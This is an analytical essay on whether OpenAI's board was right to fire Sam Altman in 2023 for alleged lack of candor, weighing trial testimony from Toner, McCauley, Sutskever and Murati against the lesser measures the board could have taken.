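# Whether Sam Altman's alleged lack of candor justified his firing by OpenAI's board in 2023 or called for a lesser measure

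## What did OpenAI's board decide in November 2023, and what is disputed about it?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, its board removed Sam Altman, one of the company's founders, as chief executive and as a director. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. He got the job of chief executive back five days later. People have argued ever since about whether he deserved to be fired or whether a milder response would have been right.

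The board's power over Altman came from OpenAI's unusual structure. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital. The nonprofit's board governed both. Its directors were responsible for ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity, rather than answering to investors. Microsoft invested $13 billion in the company between 2019 and 2023, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but had no director on the board.

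OpenAI's board had six directors. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The independent directors and Sutskever voted to remove Altman. A majority required four votes, so any one of them could have blocked the removal, and the independent directors could not have acted without a director who worked for OpenAI.

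According to Brockman, Sutskever told Altman he was fired at noon on the Friday, on a video call that included every director except Brockman. O'Brien (2023) relayed this account the next morning in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. Brockman learned in a second call that he had also been removed from the board. He quit that evening, and SiliconANGLE (2023) listed three senior researchers who left the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Over the following days most of the staff revolted, Altman had what Fortune (2025) called "a brief stint at Microsoft", and on 22 November he returned as chief executive. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and the law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board.

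### The public statement and the internal memo

OpenAI (2023) announced on the day of the firing that "a deliberative review process by the board" had led to the decision. It said the review had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It added that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". When asked, OpenAI declined to say what he had not been candid about.

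Companies rarely speak so bluntly about a departing chief executive, and many observers assumed that a large scandal lay behind the words. The next day Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to the staff to rule that out. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed the full memo, in which Lightcap wrote that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

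The memo was not a retraction by the board, because Lightcap was not a director. He wrote for a management team that the firing had taken "by surprise", and although he had talked to the board several times by then, he also told employees that he shared their concerns about the process. His denial of fraud and privacy breaches does not contradict the board's main complaint, because the board had not accused Altman of either. The board did blame Altman, however, for being "not consistently candid", whereas Lightcap described a breakdown in communication without blaming anyone in particular.

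Later claims in court cast doubt on one item on Lightcap's list, safety. While questioning Altman, Elon Musk's lawyer said that some of the former colleagues who testified about him had accused him of being untruthful about OpenAI's safety processes. If they are right, the firing had something to do with safety after all.

A few days after the vote, Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* reported a fuller explanation from a person familiar with the board's thinking. According to this person, no single incident had led to the firing. A majority of the directors had come to feel that they could not trust Altman to be fully candid, and they thought they could not oversee the development of increasingly capable technology while relying on his word. This account comes from one anonymous source, evidently close to one side, but it fits what Sutskever said under oath two years later. He testified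 that the 52-page memo on Altman's conduct he had sent to the independent directors in autumn 2023 was meant to build up a picture from many small pieces of evidence. Such a case is harder to judge from outside than a single proven lie, because so much depends on how many of the pieces hold up.

### Candor, and the steps short of firing

For a chief executive, candor means truthfully telling the board what it needs to know to do its job, without waiting to be asked. Directors of a company like OpenAI have other careers and meet only occasionally, and most of what they know about the business comes from the person they are supposed to supervise. A chief executive can answer every question accurately and still fail them by not mentioning something no director knew to ask about.

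Testifying in May 2026, Altman conceded "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", according to the courtroom log in KTVU's *Live updates*. He regretted what he called misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board". That answers an accusation of lying, but it is a weaker answer to an accusation of silence, since a board can be left uninformed without anyone intending it. Intent matters more to how severe the response should have been.

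The board had at least five options besides immediate removal:

- A reprimand. The directors would have told Altman formally, and probably in writing, what he had done wrong and what would happen if he did it again. He would have kept all his posts.
- Closer oversight. Altman would have stayed in charge, but the board would have stopped depending on him for its information. Other executives could have reported to it directly, and it could have reserved certain decisions, such as major releases or deals, for its own approval.
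- Loss of the board seat. Altman would have run the company as an employee of a board on which he no longer had a vote.
- Suspension during an inquiry. Altman would have stepped aside for some weeks while someone else ran OpenAI and outside investigators interviewed witnesses. The board would have decided his future afterward.
- A negotiated exit. Altman would still have left, but on a date, with a successor and under a public explanation that he and the board had agreed on.

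The directors did use a lesser measure on the day of the firing, but on Brockman. They removed him as chairman and from the board, and announced that he would stay on as president. He resigned within hours over Altman's dismissal as well as his own demotion, so his case is weak evidence of whether Altman would have accepted the same treatment.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about the firing tend to mix up three questions: whether Altman did what his accusers say he did, whether it was serious enough to remove him if so, and whether a milder step would have served the same purpose.

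Whether Altman was less than candid with the board is a factual question, and documents and testimony can settle much of it. Judging how serious any lack of candor was requires a view of what a chief executive owes a board and what the board may do when it doesn't get it. Whether the board should have taken a milder step depends on events that never happened, such as how Altman would have behaved after a reprimand or whether the staff would have accepted a suspension.

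Proof that Altman misled the directors would not by itself justify firing him. Someone could believe everything in Sutskever's memo and still think that the directors should have suspended Altman first and brought in lawyers. Even a person who doubted half of the memo could hold that a board has to replace a chief executive it no longer believes, because a reprimand would not restore its trust. The reversal of the firing within a week also does not show that Altman was honest with the directors.

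### The lawsuit and what the court decided

Most sworn testimony about the firing comes from a lawsuit over a different issue, OpenAI's turn toward profit. Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland in April 2026 on two claims: unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the allegation that the defendants had diverted assets given for a charitable purpose. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He also wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026).

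Musk's lawyers used the firing as evidence of character. They argued that the board's finding about candor, together with Microsoft's part in bringing Altman back, showed that he and Brockman were dishonest and no longer served the charity's mission. They spent hours of testimony on this argument, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* counts 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits in the full trial record. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, which she considered a matter for another trial. The record therefore has much more evidence about whether Altman's colleagues trusted him than about how much danger, if any, their distrust pointed to.

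On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI, because Musk had sued after the three-year time limit had run out. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. Some reports described the result more broadly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) begins by saying that the jury cleared the defendants of breaching the trust, and only then explains that the jurors found both claims too late. But the jurors answered only two of the verdict form's eight questions, both about timing, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026).

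Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters the decision was "a substantive one", because it meant Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Even on Savitt's reading, the decision concerns Musk's behavior and has no bearing on Altman's dealings with the board.

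The court therefore did not decide whether the firing was justified. It would not have done so even if the jurors had answered all eight questions, because neither claim concerned whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. The jury also did not say whom it believed. The testimony about November 2023 was given under oath, and opposing lawyers had the chance to challenge it, but no judge or jury has ruled on whether it is true.

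### What the witnesses had at stake

Nearly everyone who testified about the firing had something to gain or lose. Musk owned a rival company, xAI, and had left OpenAI's board more than five years before it fired Altman, so he did not witness the firing first-hand. Altman was defending his job and reputation. Law360, citing trial evidence and Musk's lawyers, reported that he also held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that have made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI, such as Helion Energy and Cerebras. Brockman valued his stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

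Toner and McCauley had no such financial stake in the case, but they did have a decision to defend, which had lost them their board seats and drawn considerable public scorn. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever in October 2025, she also hinted at a different motive, sympathy for Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever recalled a brief discussion, on the weekend after the firing, of merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership, and said Toner was the director most in favor. He did not know which company had approached the other. Because the discussion came after the vote, it is weak evidence of why any director voted as they did.

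Murati, who also testified, supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and the firing made her interim chief executive.

Sutskever's position is the most complicated. He told the lawyers that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with him, which is some reason to suspect that he was biased against Altman when he read the evidence. By the time he testified, he had left to start his own company but still held a financial interest in OpenAI. That interest had risen in value since he left, though his lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had a reason to go easy on OpenAI and Altman. He still confirmed that his written charge of "a consistent pattern of lying" had been his view at the time, and because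 this went against his financial interest, it is more believable that he had meant the charge. His descriptions of the board as inexperienced and its process as rushed suited OpenAI, so they need support from someone with less at stake.

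## What was Altman accused of hiding from the board or telling it falsely?

Toner and McCauley testified that Altman kept the board uninformed and sometimes misled it. The jurors in *Musk v. Altman* saw this testimony in video depositions, which are sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial. Shivon Zilis, who served on the board from 2020 until 2023 and left before the vote, testified in person about episodes that made her doubt his candor.

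Much of these witnesses' criticism of Altman was about his general attitude to supervision. But five accusations concern specific things he told the directors or didn't tell them, so it is possible to ask whether each is true.

The five allegations would not be equally serious even if all were true. Not telling the board something is usually the least serious, because a busy chief executive can forget to mention it or misjudge what the directors would want to know. A half-truth, which is accurate but omits something that would change how the directors understand it, is worse. A false statement is worse still, though it is a lie only if he knew it was false.

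Toner first spoke at length about the firing in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and "in some cases" resorted to "outright lying to the board", according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

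| Accusation | Kind of failing | Sworn testimony | Altman's reply at trial | What the board might have decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He did not tell outside directors about ChatGPT before its release | Silence | Toner, McCauley and Zilis, from their own experience as directors | General regret about "misunderstandings" | Probably nothing at the time |
| He did not disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Half-truth, because he counted as a director with no financial interest | Toner, from her own experience | He held it temporarily for tax reasons and received no money | Whether he was independent, and whether the fund was fair to OpenAI's investors |
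| He said three GPT-4 enhancements had passed the joint safety process when only one had | False statement | McCauley, agreeing to a lawyer's question | General denial of dishonesty | Whether to ask for more testing or a delay |
| He did not mention a GPT-4 test in India that lacked joint safety approval | Silence | McCauley, agreeing to a lawyer's question; Toner, on the unapproved release | General denial of dishonesty | Whether the safety process needed fixing |
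| He told one director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | False statement | McCauley, about her own words | General denial of dishonesty | Who should sit on the board |

McCauley's testimony covers four of the five, but much of it takes a weak form. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes an extract from her deposition in which a lawyer names six incidents and asks whether each was among those that led to the firing. McCauley says yes to all six, sometimes adding a few words. She was under oath and had taken part in the decision, but the lawyer chose the wording, and a "yes" contains no dates or details to check.

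The Startup Fund was not among the six, perhaps because it mattered less to the directors than the others did or because the lawyer didn't ask about it.

### ChatGPT's release

The best-known accusation against Altman is that he did not tell the board about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in the 2024 interview. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported that she repeated this under oath, saying she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a Business Insider report with a slightly different account of the same deposition, in which Toner first heard of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Neither account says that Altman told her.

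Zilis said the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that something so big had happened without any communication with the board. According to Robertson and colleagues, this was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally.

Zilis's testimony calls for some caution. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) noted. Musk's lawyers represented her, and her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. But she considered Altman a friend while she was on the board, and she sent him a warm message after the firing. Her account of ChatGPT also agrees with those of two other directors who had no such tie to Musk, so this accusation does not depend on her testimony.

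Not all of the board can have learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, because Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and as OpenAI's president and chief scientist they almost certainly knew about it. The complaint must be that nobody told the directors who worked elsewhere. Altman had the main duty to tell them, but Brockman and Sutskever evidently didn't tell them either, and Sutskever later helped to fire Altman for a lack of candor.

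Altman's defenders have a good case here. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and it ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which was less capable than the GPT-4 model then in preparation. According to Toner's deposition, OpenAI had already demonstrated GPT-4 to the directors in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out and well before GPT-4's release in March 2023. Altman may have shown the board the more powerful model and not mentioned a chat interface for an older one simply because he misjudged which would matter more. Almost nobody foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be, so hindsight may partly explain the board's alarm.

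The omission meant that OpenAI's directors could not ask questions before a very large number of people started using the system. As far as the testimony shows, it did not deprive them of a vote, since none of the three witnesses is reported as saying that directors had to approve product launches.

Toner was not surprised to have been left out. She testified that she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and that this led her to believe Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee him. Her testimony also helps Altman's case a little, because if the outside directors seldom heard about such things in advance, he wasn't departing from established practice when he didn't tell them about ChatGPT, and they had tolerated that practice for some time.

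### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young companies. Musk's complaint put its size at about $175 million, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial summary of the case.

Toner's account of how the board found out who owned the fund is the most detailed testimony on any of the five accusations. In the passage Heath published, Toner says founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board to understand the structure better, and in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned it.

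Altman's ownership of the fund mattered because OpenAI was contributing to it, and OpenAI's engineers were giving time and expertise to the companies it invested in. The benefit might not come back to OpenAI's own investors. Toner said OpenAI also treated Altman as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI, even though he ran the company. His silence about the fund therefore left the directors relying on a description of him that may not have been accurate.

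In May 2026, Altman testified that he had never received any money from the fund, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said he had temporarily been its general partner, the party that controls an investment fund, because he was the only executive without equity in OpenAI and the others would have faced "adverse tax consequences". He also said that he stays out of decisions on deals between OpenAI and companies in which he has an interest.

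Altman's explanation is believable, and if it is right, it mostly removes the suspicion that he set up the fund to enrich himself. It doesn't explain why directors had to learn about the arrangement from a conversation at a dinner. Toner called his interest a "financial stake", which he could have had without yet receiving any money, because general partners are commonly entitled to a share of future profits. Altman could have explained a tax-driven arrangement of this kind to the board in one paragraph. His explanation also relies on his position as a director without equity, which his ownership of the fund called into question.

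Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. If he already held it in 2023, he had some financial interest in OpenAI even apart from the fund.

Zilis may have been right to think that a proposed deal with Helion Energy was a bad one, but she hasn't described anything that Altman hid from her about it. Helion is trying to produce electricity from nuclear fusion, and Altman and Brockman had both invested in it when OpenAI considered a large agreement to buy its power. Zilis told the court that the proposal came "super out of left field" and was a "major bet on a speculative technology". Local News Matters (2026) listed it among the incidents that made her worry about Altman's candor. However, both men had disclosed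 their interests to the board, and neither voted on the deal.

The Helion deal shows that Altman knew how to disclose a conflict and was willing to do it, so he may have had no excuse for not doing the same with the fund. But he may also have seen Helion, in which he had invested his own money, as a real conflict and the fund as paperwork. That explanation fits his testimony, and nothing the directors have said rules it out.

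### The safety approvals and the test in India

Two of the accusations involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal body shared by OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed potentially risky models before release. OpenAI's directors could not test models themselves, so they depended on the DSB to review them and on Altman to report its decisions accurately.

The more serious of the two accusations is that Altman told the board the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. When the lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's "representation" that all three had approval was among the incidents behind the firing, she answered, "Yes, that was a factor." Her answer is good evidence that he made the statement and that the directors held it against him. It is weaker evidence that the statement was false, because the lawyer assumed so in asking the question and did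 not say how many enhancements the DSB had approved.

Toner has supported the accusation in general terms. She said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). In her deposition, she said he did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products.

The other accusation is that Altman failed to tell the board about a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without DSB review. McCauley agreed that this was also one of the incidents. Toner testified that the board learned Microsoft had released a version of the model without the DSB's approval, apparently the same episode. If so, Microsoft skipped the review, and Altman is accused of knowing about it and not telling the board. Neither woman is reported to have said when he found out, so it is hard to tell whether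 he concealed the breach or hadn't yet heard of it.

Toner's own description of the DSB could support an innocent explanation of both episodes. She told the lawyers that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies that they were fairly slapdash at first. She also compared building AI models to alchemy, because nobody had a settled way to test whether they were safe. In a new body with loose procedures, people may disagree about what has "passed". Altman may have repeated what a member of his staff told him, or assumed that approval of one feature covered the other two.

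This is possible, but it would not excuse him completely. A chief executive ought to confirm that a safety check has approved something before telling the board so, and one message to the DSB would probably have been enough. The consequences were also more direct than with ChatGPT or the fund. Directors who believed that all three enhancements had been approved had no reason to ask for more tests or a later release. If they had known about India, they could have asked how Microsoft had bypassed a process it had helped create.

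David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, said that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his view that a board could not accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. Schizer assumed the facts were as Musk's lawyer described them, so his opinion bears on how serious the accusations are but is not evidence that they are true.

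McCauley also agreed to a third, similar claim about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. This claim involves OpenAI's executives and legal department, and the directors had screenshots relating to it.

### What Altman said about Toner

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper on AI safety. It mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", tricks users play to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and described Anthropic's approach more favorably. Altman asked to speak to her. She testified that he was worried about the paper because the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI.

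Altman had some grounds to complain about Toner's paper, since a director who publishes criticism of her own company during a government investigation can cause it trouble. A chief executive may reasonably tell the other directors that she should go, but Altman is accused of misleading them. He allegedly told another director that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley agreed in her deposition that this was a misrepresentation. In the 2024 interview Hetzner reported, Toner accused Altman of lying to other directors after the paper came out so that they would force her out.

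McCauley's "yes" is stronger evidence on this point than it is elsewhere. She did not need to know how the DSB worked or what Altman knew about a test in India, only whether she had said that Toner should leave, and nobody is better placed to know that. Her answer cannot establish exactly what Altman told the other director. People often make a remark sound stronger when they pass it on, so a lukewarm comment by McCauley about the paper could have become a demand for Toner's departure when Altman repeated it, or when the other director reported it back.

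If Altman did invent the remark, the pressure of running a fast-growing company does not excuse it. The directors decided who sat on the board, and the claim could have helped form a majority to remove one of the three outside directors who supervised him. According to Toner, the directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman.

She also described an earlier attempt to remove a director. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest was too large for him to stay. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a product called Poe that gave users access to language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner was surprised, because the directors had recently agreed that a conflict became unacceptable when someone was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, and Quora wasn't doing that. When she pointed this out, Brockman gave a different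 reason, saying that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was making communication inside OpenAI difficult.

Toner then persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo about the problem before anyone considered removing D'Angelo. She says she later learned that Altman had never tried to solve it, and had only told D'Angelo that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise the company more actively.

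Her account is only partly first-hand, because she took part in the emails and the phone call but must have heard about Altman's conversation with D'Angelo from somebody else. The conflict was also real, since D'Angelo was running a business that sold access to OpenAI's competitors. Still, the reasons changed, and Altman allegedly never had the conversation in the form he promised. This makes it somewhat harder to believe that the dispute over Toner six months later was a simple misunderstanding.

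### Altman's testimony about his honesty

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination of Altman on 12 May 2026 by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said, "I believe so." Molo told him that people who had done business with him had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman answered, "I have heard people say that."

Molo asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, and Altman replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Molo said that was not the question and asked again. "I do not think so," Altman said, according to DW. That is less than a flat no, but a careful witness might well hedge when asked about his entire career.

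Molo spent much of this part of the cross-examination listing people who had called Altman dishonest, until Judge Gonzalez Rogers told him to move on. The jury heard a lot about Altman's reputation, but that does not settle whether he told the board that three enhancements had passed when only one had. Altman said he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also said he did not know of some of the specific accusations (CNN report carried by Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

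It is odd that Altman was still unaware of the accusations in 2026. Toner had made several of them in public two years earlier, and journalists had published McCauley's deposition in January. He had a better excuse in November 2023. He testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further, so he could not have answered the accusations on the day they fired him.

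As far as the trial coverage shows, Altman replied in detail to only one of the five accusations, the one about the Startup Fund. To the others he gave only his general answer, that there had been misunderstandings and he had not intended to deceive.

### Misunderstandings or a pattern?

Together, the innocent explanations form a coherent account. OpenAI was growing very fast. Altman thought of ChatGPT as a minor release, and he treated his ownership of the fund as a technicality that brought him no profit. The DSB was new and disorganized, and he was mistaken about some of its decisions or hadn't yet heard about them. He misreported a colleague's opinion during a quarrel. On this account, he was careless and possibly impatient with part-time directors, but he did not set out to deceive anyone.

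The directors answered that they had heard explanations like these too many times. Toner said in 2024 that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation". After years of this, she said, all four directors who fired him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. She testified that the directors used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

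The five alleged failings can be good evidence together even if each is open to doubt. All of them left the board knowing less than it should have or gave Altman more freedom from it. An honest but disorganized chief executive should also make mistakes in the other direction, such as alarming the board needlessly or reporting that a model was still waiting for an approval it already had. The directors also learned of at least two of the failings by chance, at a dinner and on social media, whereas Sutskever collected the material for his memo to build a case.

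But Altman did sometimes keep the board properly informed, and the directors had no reason to remember those occasions, which weakens the argument. He disclosed his interest in Helion, and the board saw GPT-4 long before the public did. He also told the directors that he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman whom he expected to rejoin the board. Toner thought the idea showed "total disregard for the board's independence". The idea did show poor judgment, but she knew about it because Altman had raised it, and he gave it up when she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

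Part of the pattern concerned oversight rather than candor. The directors spent months trying to add an AI safety expert to the board. Toner agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that Altman had stalled, and she recalled that he generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. He was entitled to argue for a more commercial board if he wanted one. But such delay is evidence that he resisted oversight, which Toner listed separately from honesty when she explained her vote.

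Every accusation also comes from Toner or McCauley. Once a person has stopped trusting someone, an ambiguous incident starts to look like another lie, and five doubtful accusations from people who had discussed them with each other are weaker evidence than five from strangers. This doesn't make the two women unreliable, and there is little dispute about the basic facts on ChatGPT and the fund. But the pattern can't be used to prove the individual accusations. If the directors were wrong about the safety approvals and about what Altman had said of Toner, the remaining complaint would be that he told his board too little, which is a much more ordinary one.

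### Which accusations are gravest, and which have the best proof?

If every accusation is true as stated, Altman's claim about the three safety approvals is the most serious. It gave false assurance to a board whose purpose was to make sure that powerful AI was safe and beneficial. The directors could not easily check it, and it could have led them to allow a release. The alleged lie about Toner comes next, because it put nobody outside the company at risk, but its apparent aim was to remove one of the few people who could hold Altman to account. One could reasonably rank it first, since it is harder to explain as a careless mistake.

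I would rank the India test third, assuming Altman knew about it, because he would then have kept quiet about a failure in the safety process. The Startup Fund is fourth because, although the directors needed to know about it to judge his independence, there is no evidence that he made money from it. ChatGPT's release is last, though it is the accusation most people remember.

The order is almost reversed if the claims are ranked by strength of proof. The claims about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund are the best supported. Three former directors have testified about ChatGPT, and Altman is not reported to have contradicted them. Toner's account of the Startup Fund is specific, and Altman has confirmed that he held the controlling position. The claim about the Toner remark falls in the middle, because McCauley has testified under oath about what she did not say, but there is no record of Altman's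 own words. Two witnesses support the claim that a release went ahead in India without approval, but there is little evidence of what Altman knew. The claim about the three approvals has the weakest support, which consists of a brief answer to a lawyer's question and Toner's general statements.

So the accusations that are easiest to prove would justify little more than a warning, and the one that would matter most if true has the least public evidence. Better evidence may well exist. The DSB's records for the three enhancements, together with the minutes of the meeting at which Altman described them, would probably show whether he told the board something false, but not whether he knew it was false.

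## What did executives say about manipulation, and how well was it checked?

The independent directors saw Altman mostly at board meetings, so they relied on people who worked with him every day, mainly Sutskever and Murati, to learn how he ran OpenAI between meetings. Both said he manipulated his executives, chiefly by telling one person one thing and another something different. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

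The executives' evidence differs in kind from what Toner and McCauley said about their own dealings with Altman. In the examples Sutskever discussed under oath, Altman misleads or unsettles his staff, but he doesn't tell the board anything false. The board's announcement concerned only his communications with the board.

Sutskever thought the directors should care anyway. He said at trial that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help a company reach any grand goal, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The directors also had a more direct reason to care, because they knew far less about OpenAI than its executives did. If Altman was misleading people who could easily check what he told them, he could probably mislead the board too.

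### How Sutskever came to write the memo

In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had already discussed Altman with the three independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He then put together the 52 pages. On the first page he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and "pitting" them against one another, repeating what he had already told the directors. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, he said "termination."

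Sutskever was therefore collecting evidence for a conclusion he had already reached, as prosecutors do. That doesn't make the evidence false, but such a file is likely to leave out whatever helps the accused, so someone else has to look for that. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reports that he gathered evidence for about a year. His deposition suggests something less systematic. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and he collected the screenshots when the directors asked for them.

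Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." As a result, Altman, who was best placed to point out any mistakes in the memo, did not see it. Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo criticizing Brockman, which he said various lawyers now have.

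Sutskever and Toner had probably not been plotting together for long. He testified that he hadn't dealt with her often in 2023. He thought her October paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. At one point he supported asking her to leave the board, an idea he had discussed with Altman.

### The examples in the memo

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about several of the memo's examples. In one, he had written that Altman lied, undermined him and Murati, and set Jakub Pachocki against him. Pachocki was a senior OpenAI researcher who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

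If Altman promised both men the same authority, knowing he could keep only one promise, he deceived at least one of them. But managers also say incompatible things because they haven't made up their minds or hate to disappoint anyone. Sutskever's answer doesn't include Altman's words or when he said them, so it can't show which happened. Pachocki, one of the three senior researchers who quit on the day of the firing, evidently did not want Altman gone, although he may have come out of the dispute better than Sutskever did.

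Another example dates from before Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know them precisely, but his impression was that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright.

Leaving two rivals in suspense can harm a company, and some people would call it manipulation if Altman did it on purpose. But it is not lying, and the episode was old, since Amodei had left OpenAI about three years before the memo. The directors could reasonably use it as background to more recent complaints, though it added little to a case about candor.

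The memo also claimed that Altman had set Amodei's sister Daniela, another founder of Anthropic, against Murati. Sutskever said he had heard this from Murati.

The weakest example concerns Altman's departure from Y Combinator, which he ran before he worked full-time at OpenAI. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed him out for "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". He got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, the chief operating officer. The story had passed through at least three people before the directors read it, and Sutskever had not checked it with Lightcap. Y Combinator's founders, Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston, have given a milder account in which Altman agreed to leave.

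If accurate, the story would have been important, because the same behavior at two organizations is harder to blame on the pressures of one. The directors therefore had good reason to check it with someone who had been at Y Combinator at the time.

Sutskever was just as casual in checking a claim about Brockman. He wrote that Stripe, the payments company where Brockman worked before OpenAI, had "essentially fired" him. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and did not ask Brockman about it. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

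### What Murati said under oath

In a video deposition shown to the jury on 6 May 2026, Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times. By then she had left OpenAI and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she had a commercial reason to make him look bad. When a lawyer asked whether, by the fall of 2023, she had perceived him as candid, truthful and honest with her, she replied, "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She also agreed that he had undermined her and set other executives against one another.

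These answers are too general to test. Few people who have run a large company could expect every colleague to say they were always candid. But Murati also described a specific episode involving the DSB.

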